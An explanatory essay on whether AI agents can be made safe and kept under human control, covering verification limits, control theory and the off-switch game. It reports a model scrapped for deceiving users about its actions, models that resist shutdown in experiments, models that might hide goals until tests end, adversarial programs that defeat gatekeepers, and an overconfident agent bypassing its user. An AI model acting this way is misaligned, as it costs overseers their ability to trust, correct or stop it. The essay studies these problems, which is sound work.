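# Can AI Be Made Safe and Kept Under Human Control?

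## What safety, control and autonomy mean here

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. The closely related problem of human control is whether people can still set, change and reach their goals once AI systems make decisions for them. Both subjects are older than current AI, but they have become practical concerns because companies now sell agents. Agents are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor to take actions over several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers.

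The abilities of these agents have grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that an agent is expected to complete at a given rate, such as half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR has few very long tasks to test with. By November 2026, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

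AI models do less well at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tried six leading models on the group's own work tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

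People are giving AI agents access to their accounts. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents for ChatGPT subscribers. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user has left (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). Since December, Dots have also been able to sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought has become $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likened delegating to a Dot to delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff. The day before the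 launch, OpenAI announced that it was scrapping a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026).

### Three meanings of "safe"

Can an agent like this be safe? People who disagree about the answer are often using the word differently.

In the strictest sense, called absolute safety here, a safe system is one that cannot possibly do harm. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can access a bank account will not meet this standard, because one conceivable way of causing a loss is enough to fail it. A human bookkeeper would fail it too. The only general way to make a system absolutely safe is to remove its power to act, which also removes most of its usefulness.

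A second meaning of "safe" is tolerable risk, where harm is possible but its likelihood and size stay below a level that somebody has agreed to accept. Societies treat aircraft and medicines this way. An agent could be safe in this sense if someone with the authority to do so sets the level and someone can measure whether the agent stays below it. Measuring this is hard. METR publishes time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, and explains that a 99% figure would need many more tasks and would be more sensitive to broken ones. Even a 99% success rate may not be good enough, because an agent that makes twenty payments a day would still make a mistake every five days on average.

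The remaining meaning of safety is that harm is recoverable, so when things go wrong, people notice in time and can put them right. Safety in this sense depends more on the action than on the agent. A user can withdraw a mistaken refund request or delete a bad draft, but cannot make a stranger forget a bank password that the agent has disclosed. An agent with a mediocre error rate may therefore be safe while it only writes drafts, and one with a much lower error rate may be unsafe once it sends them.

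Recoverability depends on time, because people who have the means to stop a machine can still act too late. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). At the time, programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand whatever a machine does, but they may do so only long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless.

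Wiener's argument depends on information as much as on speed. Patients with ataxia may have sound muscles and still fall over, because they cannot sense the position of their body. Similarly, an off-switch does little good if people learn too late that they should press it. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen even if nothing in the factory moves fast. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in before an action is complete and irrevocable, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want.

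The warning applies only when an action is irreversible or when people learn of it late. A fast agent whose payments wait overnight in a queue is less worrying than a slow one whose payments go through immediately. But METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a Dot works while its user is away.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

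*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of people's goals, whereas most writing on "loss of control" describes people who can no longer restrain a machine. In the paper's definition, control is the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and nobody controls a lottery win, because buying a ticket doesn't reliably produce one. Influence over things is not enough either, since a farmer with a great harvest still goes hungry if he cannot cook.

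Chin and colleagues list four conditions for being in control, and a delivery company, one of their own examples, can illustrate all of them.

The company must be able to set goals and change them. It wants parcels to arrive on time at a cost it can afford. When bad weather closes a road, the plan for one truck no longer works, and the managers have to reroute the goods, delay them or cancel the delivery. If they cannot drop the old plan, they have lost some control, however well the trucks run.

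Control also needs a working loop of repeated sensing, deciding and intervening. At a delivery company, for example, managers find out which parcels are late, choose a response and change the routes, and then they have to check what the change did. Much of the intervening is indirect. The company sets rules and bonuses that make the driver likely to take the truck to the right place.

Control also requires capacity, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called "requisite variety". The company needs enough different responses to handle the disturbances it will face. For the December rush, for example, it needs spare trucks and someone to reassign them. It also has to check and respond often enough. A dispatcher who reads the reports once a month is too late to rescue today's parcels, the same problem as Wiener's slow driver.

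Last, the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the whole. The driver and the company must share the goal of delivering the right parcels on time, but their other goals can differ. It doesn't matter to the company if the driver is saving for a guitar. A bonus for speed alone, however, could soon bring the driver's goals into conflict with the company's.

If an AI agent takes over the dispatcher's job, the managers must still be able to change its goals, see what it is doing and respond quickly enough, and have reason to think that it pursues what they want.

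No one meets the four conditions perfectly. Chin and colleagues argue that "absolute control" is impossible, because no goal is certain to be achieved, loops fail, no system has a response to every disturbance, and delegation hands some power to others. Capacity also trades off against alignment. A driver with wide discretion can cope with more surprises but has more ways to work against the company, and tight rules reduce both. Control at a higher level can even require giving up some control at a lower one, as when experts find good solutions only if their managers leave them room.

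It also follows that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence can no longer reliably do their job, even though no AI system has taken them over. This can happen with AI well short of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work.

The social theorists Watson and Brezovec hold that nobody can command a political system from outside, only disturb it, and that control over such systems is a fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives these critics recommend, such as watching how a system operates and shaping its conditions, come close to their own definition of control. That seems right, and it makes the dispute largely one of emphasis. It is more awkward that Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to whoever sets the goal. A public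 that slowly learned to ask for less, because AI systems had taken over the rest, might still reach every goal it set. Chin and colleagues do count some retreats as failures, such as swapping productive goals for unproductive ones, but someone still has to judge which goals were worth keeping.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent's ability is what it can accomplish. Its granted autonomy is how much people permit it to decide and do without their approval. News coverage often confuses the two. In one version of this mistake, which METR warns against, people take a time horizon of 12 hours to mean that an agent can act alone for 12 hours, when it measures the difficulty of tasks.

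An AI system can have high ability and little granted autonomy, or the reverse. A model able to do a week of expert programming may have permission only to suggest changes, while a crude script may have permission to delete a customer database. Ability comes from training and engineering, and people discover it by testing. People decide how much autonomy to grant, and they can make that decision in advance, write it down (there are scales for grading autonomy) and revise it. When OpenAI requires the user's approval for a purchase, it lowers the agent's granted autonomy without changing its ability.

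Permission, however, limits an agent only if something enforces it. A Dot that can sign in to a website can do more there than its user intended. It stays within bounds either because software blocks the action or because the agent is disposed to follow its instructions. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do, and granted autonomy adds what it is permitted to do. GPT-6.1 Astra shows why the difference matters. An agent that misreports its own actions damages the sensing part of the control loop, so its user may not learn that it has overstepped.

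### What "pro-human" adds

Control in this sense leaves open which decisions people ought to keep for themselves. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a political answer to that question. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from technology, published it on 4 March 2026. Participants wrote the text over several workshops, and the coalition met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. The meeting dates, 26 to 28 January, appear at the top of the institute's own copy of the declaration.

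The signatories are unusually varied. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In total, 908 individuals and 313 organisations have signed, including teachers' and actors' unions, evangelical groups and Progressive Democrats of America. This breadth makes their agreement less precise, since signatories endorse only "the spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the American union federation, attached its own statement, in which it focuses on work and rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

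The 33 principles fall under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the responsibility and accountability of AI companies. The principles on control come first. Humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI, and should have the authority and capacity to understand, guide, forbid and override AI systems. Powerful systems need an off-switch that works promptly. Developers must not design systems to self-replicate, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. If it is not obvious that a highly autonomous system can be controlled, it needs independent review before development starts. The signatories also want a conditional ban on superintelligence.

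Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey that the Institute commissioned of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. In the headline result, 80% preferred the pro-human vision, which combined human control with child protection, privacy, limits on concentrated power and corporate accountability, while 10% preferred fast progress with few heavy rules. A voter who cared only about children would have picked the first option, so a narrower question is better evidence of support for human control. On that question, 77% wanted AI to stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop it, while 11% would give it more independence for speed and scale. On single principles, 85% agreed that humans should be able to override AI systems and 83% that operators should be able to shut powerful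 ones down promptly. The Institute was also running an advertising campaign of up to $8 million on the same theme. The poll shows that the idea of human control is popular in the United States, but because agreeing with a principle required no sacrifice, it does not show how much convenience people would give up for it.

Being safe and being pro-human are different properties, though they overlap, and the Declaration calls for safety tests and independent standards. Suppose an insurer hands all its claims decisions to an AI system that rarely errs, and customers can have its errors reversed within a day. The system is safe by the standards of tolerable risk and recoverable harm. But it is not pro-human if it also replaces everyone who used to decide claims and leaves nobody at the company who understands the decisions well enough to change the policy. Conversely, an AI medical assistant that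 leaves every choice to the doctor but occasionally states a lethal dose with complete confidence is pro-human but unsafe.

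## Whether safety can be proved before a system runs

An agent that passes a thousand tests may still fail the next one, so absolute safety would need a proof that covers every situation in advance. In formal verification, engineers state exactly what a program must and must not do, then prove mathematically that it complies. They have done this for train scheduling and for an operating system, but several papers argue that nobody can do it for advanced AI. Their argument starts from the question of whether a given ordinary program ever stops.

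### Why no method works for every program

Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers. Others run for ever, such as one that counts upwards from zero until it reaches a negative number. The halting problem is to work out, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will finish. Running the program answers this only if it finishes, because a program that has run for a million steps may finish on the next step or never.

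The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose there were a perfect checker, a program that reads any other program and always answers this question correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers "it stops", the program loops for ever, and if the checker answers "it runs for ever", the program stops. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist. The proof does not depend on the checker's speed or its designer's skill, so better computers and better AI cannot get round the result.

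The same reasoning applies to safety. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that must decide, from the code alone, whether each may run. One rule is that a program must never open the safe. Suppose the assistant submits a program with the instructions "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". The program works on the puzzle without touching anything outside itself. If it finds a solution, it opens the safe. If the puzzle has no solution, it searches forever and never reaches the second instruction. The program is therefore safe exactly when its search never stops. A gatekeeper that could recognise every safe program could also tell whether any given search stops, which Turing proved is impossible. Computer scientists call such an argument a reduction, because it turns an old unsolvable problem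 into the new one.

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, as 8 is 3 + 5 and 10 is 3 + 7. Nobody has found an exception below four quintillion (4 × 10¹⁸), but the conjecture was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. The program is a few lines long and all its code is visible, but certifying it as safe requires proving the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps and the safe stayed shut, but that test cannot rule out the safe opening later. A control program, which looked for a square number of at least one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

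In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to behaviour in general. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, such as leaking a password, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The proof uses the same trick, with a program that first solves a puzzle and then behaves in the way at issue. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. A checker can easily establish whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines or contains the instruction to open the safe.

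### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to superintelligence. Their version of the puzzle program carries out an arbitrary computation and then harms people. No procedure can always tell whether the computation will finish, so none can tell for every program whether it will harm anyone. To extend this result to a superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. In the 2021 journal version, they concluded that total containment is "in principle, impossible".

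Containment here means a strategy that blocks the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act at all other times. Locking the machine up permanently would prevent harm but not count as containment, because it would also block harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues rule out a filter that never makes a mistake in either direction.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected that engineers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. They pointed out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write code in a way that makes it easier to verify. The argument they were answering assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, but its designers could build it not to. A person with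 pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, and nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

CSER is right about the logic. The theorem leaves open whether any given AI system is safe and whether someone can prove it. The same distinction weakens a broader claim in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. There may be no general method for answering some question about such a system, but that need not be the question a safety engineer is asking.

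But this reply is less reassuring than it may seem. A modern AI model is a particular program, but one that is very hard to reason about. Training sets its billions of numbers, and nobody writes it line by line with a proof in mind. Agents with a code editor also keep writing and running new programs, which comes close to the unlimited behaviour that Alfonseca and colleagues assumed. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and regards this as a great potential source of risk.

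Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, tried to describe a verifiable design. They accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build systems from components already proved to be aligned, combined only by operations that provably preserve alignment, rather than check an arbitrary system afterwards. This yields infinitely many provably aligned systems without a general test for alignment.

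The simplest case in the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) is an ordinary neural network. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, and in principle someone could check them all. This is infeasible because even a 300-bit input, fewer than 40 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

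Melo and colleagues therefore add a filter. A "judge" program checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless default instead. The combined system never returns an output that the judge rejects, and proving this doesn't require knowing what goes on inside the network.

Melo and colleagues admit that the main obstacle in practice is writing the judge, the program that determines whether an output is acceptable. The design also needs a harmless default for every input. Doing nothing is harmless for a chatbot but not for a system that is landing an aircraft. The guarantee also covers only one output at a time, whereas an agent runs its model in a loop. The loop may never end, and a series of acceptable outputs may add up to something unacceptable. Melo and colleagues would cap the number of steps or build the model so that it must reach a final state. They add that guaranteed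 halting only makes alignment checkable in principle. The system may still be misaligned, and the check may take too long.

### What a gatekeeper can guarantee

Pérez-Acle works out what a gatekeeper can still do when it cannot sort programs perfectly. Every verdict must come with a "receipt", meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. For a program that opens the safe, the receipt is the number of steps it takes, since anyone can run the program for that many steps and see the safe open. Some programs that never open it also have a receipt, in the form of a proof, but no system of receipts covers all of them. Given enough time, a gatekeeper can therefore confirm every violation of a prohibition but not every case of compliance.

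Some rules are harder still, because neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed in general. One example is a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer. A customer who is still waiting may get one tomorrow, and an answer to one customer is no evidence that the next will get one. A secrecy rule has the same problem if it requires a report to read the same whichever of two secret memos the program received. If one version of the report is shorter so far, the program may just be slower at producing it. Developers can avoid some of this trouble by choosing rules that a program satisfies by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

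If a program has a time limit, the gatekeeper can run it in a sandbox, a sealed environment, until the limit and see what it does. Reading the code instead does not always save time, because Turing's trick still works. A program can run the gatekeeper's check on itself and, if the check finishes early enough, use the remaining time to do the opposite of what it predicted. A gatekeeper that is right about every program must therefore spend nearly the whole limit on some of them. Pérez-Acle built such an adversary against each of eight gatekeepers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the full run was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

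A gatekeeper can work without judging every program correctly. It needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and excludes every program it must refuse. It may admit or refuse the rest. One such list is all programs that do not contain the instruction to open the safe. Working systems already do something similar. The eBPF verifier, for example, admits extensions to an operating system's core only if it can prove them safe.

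The drawback is that some harmless programs get rejected. Pérez-Acle measured this on complete sets of tiny model programs by admitting only those with no forbidden action anywhere in them. This test admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five. Longer rulebooks can certify more safe programs, but never all of them. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, one can write a program of about the same length that takes a forbidden action if the rulebook certifies it and otherwise does nothing. The rulebook can never certify this program, so the program does nothing and is safe, but the rulebook has missed it.

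To measure how often this matters, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9% and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. The exception was secrecy, for which the test wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of compliant programs however long it ran, because those programs published the same endless sequence at two different speeds.

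Undetected violations are thus rare among random programs but certain among programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. An agent's code doesn't closely resemble either group, and Pérez-Acle does not offer the simulations as an estimate of how real agents behave. How often an agent's violations go undetected depends heavily on whether it is trying to get past the gatekeeper.

Developers can also avoid the theorems' limits by dropping one of the conditions. The theorems assume a programming language that can express any computation, a rule about what a program does rather than how its code is written, and a requirement for machine-checkable evidence. The result on time limits applies only to gatekeepers that must always answer and always be right, so it does not cover one that refuses in doubtful cases. The adversary also needs a copy of the gatekeeper's code, which the developer can withhold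 from the agent.

A more serious limitation for practical use is that opening the safe is a single, well-defined instruction, which Pérez-Acle acknowledges is not a model of harm. An agent that defrauds a customer by email uses the same "send" instruction as one that answers a query, so a list that excluded the instruction would exclude all email.

### Systems that modify themselves

A safety certificate applies to the program that somebody checked. If an AI system can rewrite its own code, the certificate may be out of date after the first change. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that this problem has no general solution. The proof models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Under the proof's assumptions, whether the successor has the same safety status as the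 original is a property of the original program's behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide it for every program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do, and that such systems are no longer general.

The theorem holds, but it assumes that the rule is "disruptive", which means, among other things, that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes.

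The conclusion also goes further than the proof. The proof covers programs whose present safety is unknown, whereas a developer would start from a program already certified as safe. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a successor that answers only the input 0 and hangs on everything else. This rule makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next one will be unsafe. The question is undecidable only for someone who does not know whether the current version is safe. Under some other rules, such as one that inserts a new unsolved puzzle at each change, the question stays undecidable even with a certificate, but a developer who controls the rule can avoid those.

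A system can also keep its certificate while it goes on changing. Suppose a program outputs the same even number for every input, and a rule adds two to that number at each change. The rule also makes any program that outputs an odd number hang on every input except 0, so the rule counts as disruptive. Starting from 0, successive versions output 2, 4, 6 and so on without end. Each version behaves differently from the last, but a one-line proof covers them all, because an even number plus two is even. This toy example meets the theorem's conditions but contradicts its conclusion.

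Gumbau Mezquita adds that a second AI system cannot solve this problem by supervising the first, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. This is true only if the supervisor has to work everything out for itself. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. With "proof-carrying code", the system that proposes an action supplies the proof, and the checker can be small and fixed. The drawback, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, is that the system cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

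### How much checking costs

Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that the effort needed to verify an AI system grows exponentially with its capability, while society becomes less willing to tolerate errors. The most solid of the paper's five "pillars of impossibility" is a proof that verification is "coNP-complete". Roughly, this means that one harmful input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but no known method can quickly rule out harmful inputs for every system. Yao defends this focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable AI will seek out the rare situations where safeguards fail. That is a good reason to guard against the worst inputs, but it doesn't show that developers must build the systems that are hardest to check.

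Yao's argument that safe systems have "measure zero", meaning that one picked at random would have no chance of being safe, is weaker. The proof sketch relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe systems being infinitely thin, but a region with such a boundary can still have a size, as the disc inside a circle does. Yao also sampled 50,000 simple random policies and found that 186 of them (0.372%) met a safety threshold of 1%. Yao presents this as support, but if safe policies had measure zero, we would expect to find none.

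The claim that the time needed grows exponentially lost its usual support in October 2026. If the classes P and NP differ, a coNP-completeness proof implies that no general method runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, but it doesn't show that the time must be exponential. For stronger claims, computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that, under this hypothesis, the hardest cases of a standard logic problem take exponential time, so each added variable multiplies the work by a fixed factor. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that, according to Aaronson (2026), takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps for n variables, so the factor falls towards one as the problem grows.

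Gumbau Mezquita's paper has a similar gap. Its conclusion that some safety specifications take at least exponential time to check rests on the standard assumption that P differs from PSPACE. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time checking, so a procedure could still be slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have closed the gap.

None of this makes verification easier in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm just tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Turing's and Rice's undecidability results and Pérez-Acle's result on time limits still hold, because none of them assumes anything about how fast logic problems can be solved.

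### Finite tests and endless interpretations

Developers mostly test AI models rather than prove that they are safe, and the philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that testing cannot establish safety either. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, Arvan (2025) compares two rules that a language model might have learned. The first is to tell humans the truth. The second is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its goals. Every test result before that date fits both rules equally well. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later date, and the possible variations are endless. Arvan concludes that researchers cannot find out which rule a model has learned until it misbehaves. He thinks looking inside the model does not help, because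 that evidence also comes from a tiny share of the situations the model could face.

In this form the argument is the ordinary problem of induction, with a language model as the example. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point with an invented colour, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and has been examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and has not. Until that date, every green emerald anyone has examined is also grue. Likewise, the fact that a bridge has held so far is consistent with its collapsing next Tuesday. People still cross bridges, because two hypotheses can fit the evidence equally well without being equally likely. There are infinitely many misaligned rules, but their total probability can still be small, just as 1/200, 1/400, 1/800 and so on add up to only 1/100.

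Arvan also overstates the number of cases. He writes of an "uncountably large" number of possible prompts, but a model that accepts prompts up to a fixed length has only a finite number of them. There are far too many to test one by one, but a proof can cover many cases at once, as the proof of Pythagoras's theorem does for all right-angled triangles.

Two of Arvan's points, however, apply to language models but not to bridges. First, models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and a model with hidden goals would have a reason to behave well until the test was over. This makes his second rule much less far-fetched than grue. Second, no safety test has put a model in real control of critical infrastructure, so there is no direct evidence for the situation that matters most. Both points are about actual models, and researchers can investigate them. They make a good test result weaker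 evidence than it would be for a bridge, but not worthless, since OpenAI did detect GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptions.

Arvan's own remedy also relies on induction. He proposes making AI behave well in the way societies make people behave well, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But a model that might start lying on some future date might also stop responding to deterrents on that date, and no amount of past success with deterrence could rule that out.

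## Whether a capable system would accept being stopped or corrected

If nobody can prove in advance that an AI system will behave well, people need to be able to stop it when it behaves badly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio lecture in which Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This works only if the machine leaves the switch alone, and an agent that can write code and send emails may be able to interfere with it.

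### Why a goal can be a reason to stay on

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The AI researcher Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it's "dead". Even a robot that places no value on its own existence will deliver more coffee if nobody can switch it off on the way. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea as the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that some means, including self-preservation, help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

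An agent will not necessarily do something just because it would serve one of its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, and staying on can serve one while violating another. If the coffee robot also cares about doing what its owner asks, whether it stops when told to depends on how much weight it gives each goal. Thorstad adds that arguments about human extinction need the stronger premise that agents would resist shutdown even when carrying on leads to catastrophe. A catastrophe would make many goals impossible to achieve, including fetching coffee for people.

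In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks how much follows from rationality alone by working out which choices an agent with random desires would tend to make. The agent has some bias towards preserving its current desires, as Bostrom thought, and towards choices that leave less to chance. But Gallow concludes that we should not think it more likely than not to choose its own survival. For power-seeking, two biases conflict. The agent is biased towards an early choice that keeps more options open, because more possible plans start with it, but biased against those plans because they leave more to chance. Gallow does not know which bias is stronger.

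The size of the tendency matters as much as its direction. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls a goal "strictly" convergent if a random agent is more likely than not to choose the option that serves it better, and "absolutely" convergent if the agent is almost certain to. A 51% tendency would count as strict convergence, but the prediction that a superintelligence will resist shutdown whatever it wants requires something close to absolute convergence. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, also dispute the part of the thesis about correction. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, so letting people change them would not make it irrational.

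These objections weaken the claim that resistance follows from intelligence alone. They are less reassuring about agents on sale today, because developers do not pick desires at random. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and Omohundro's argument applies to that kind of goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's point, arguing that the case for power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about how a particular system works. Experiments have found that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, though clearer instructions often reduce or remove the resistance.

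### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether a rational agent could have a positive reason to leave its off-switch working. In their model, the system moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The system aims to produce as much value as possible for the person. Switching off is worth zero, but the system is unsure how much the person would value the action.

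Suppose an agent finds what looks like a duplicate hotel booking and considers cancelling it. The agent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the booking is a duplicate. Cancelling is worth +10 to the user if it is and −20 if it is not. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, slightly better than switching off, which is worth 0. If the agent asks first and the user always judges correctly, the user will approve the cancellation only when the booking is a duplicate, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

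This result holds generally for a system that aims at the person's good. If the person is a perfect judge, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action might turn out either good or bad. This is because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is harmful.

Real users make mistakes. If the user judges wrongly at a rate e, both by blocking good cancellations and by approving bad ones, deferring is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. This is better than acting at once as long as e is below 6/13, about 0.46, so at this level of doubt the agent should consult even a poor judge. If the agent becomes 99% sure that the booking is a duplicate, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. Deferring is then better only if e is below about 0.02, so the agent should not consult a user who is wrong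 one time in forty.

| Probability that the action is good | Best choice without asking | Value of asking | Asking wins while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Switch off (0) | 5 − 15e | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | Act (1) | 7 − 13e | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | Act (7) | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | Act (9.7) | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

The system therefore has less incentive to defer as it grows more confident and as the people overseeing it become less reliable. Both may happen as AI improves, because a more capable system will often have better grounds for confidence and its work will be harder for people to judge.

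Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same trade-off for a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the system's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how sharply the person's probability of approving rises with the true value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the system's best guess. The first term is the benefit of asking someone who responds to the facts when the system is unsure. The second is the system's expected loss if the overruling were random, as when lightning strikes the switch. When the system is nearly certain, the variance is close to zero and only the loss remains. The paper's example of justified confidence is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should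 not offer the toddler a big red off-switch.

If the agent's confidence is justified, bypassing an error-prone user is the right choice by the user's own standards. The danger is that the agent may be overconfident. Suppose the true probability in the hotel example is 0.7, the agent believes it is 0.99, and the user errs 5% of the time. The agent cancels without asking, which produces an average value of 1, when asking would have produced 6.35.

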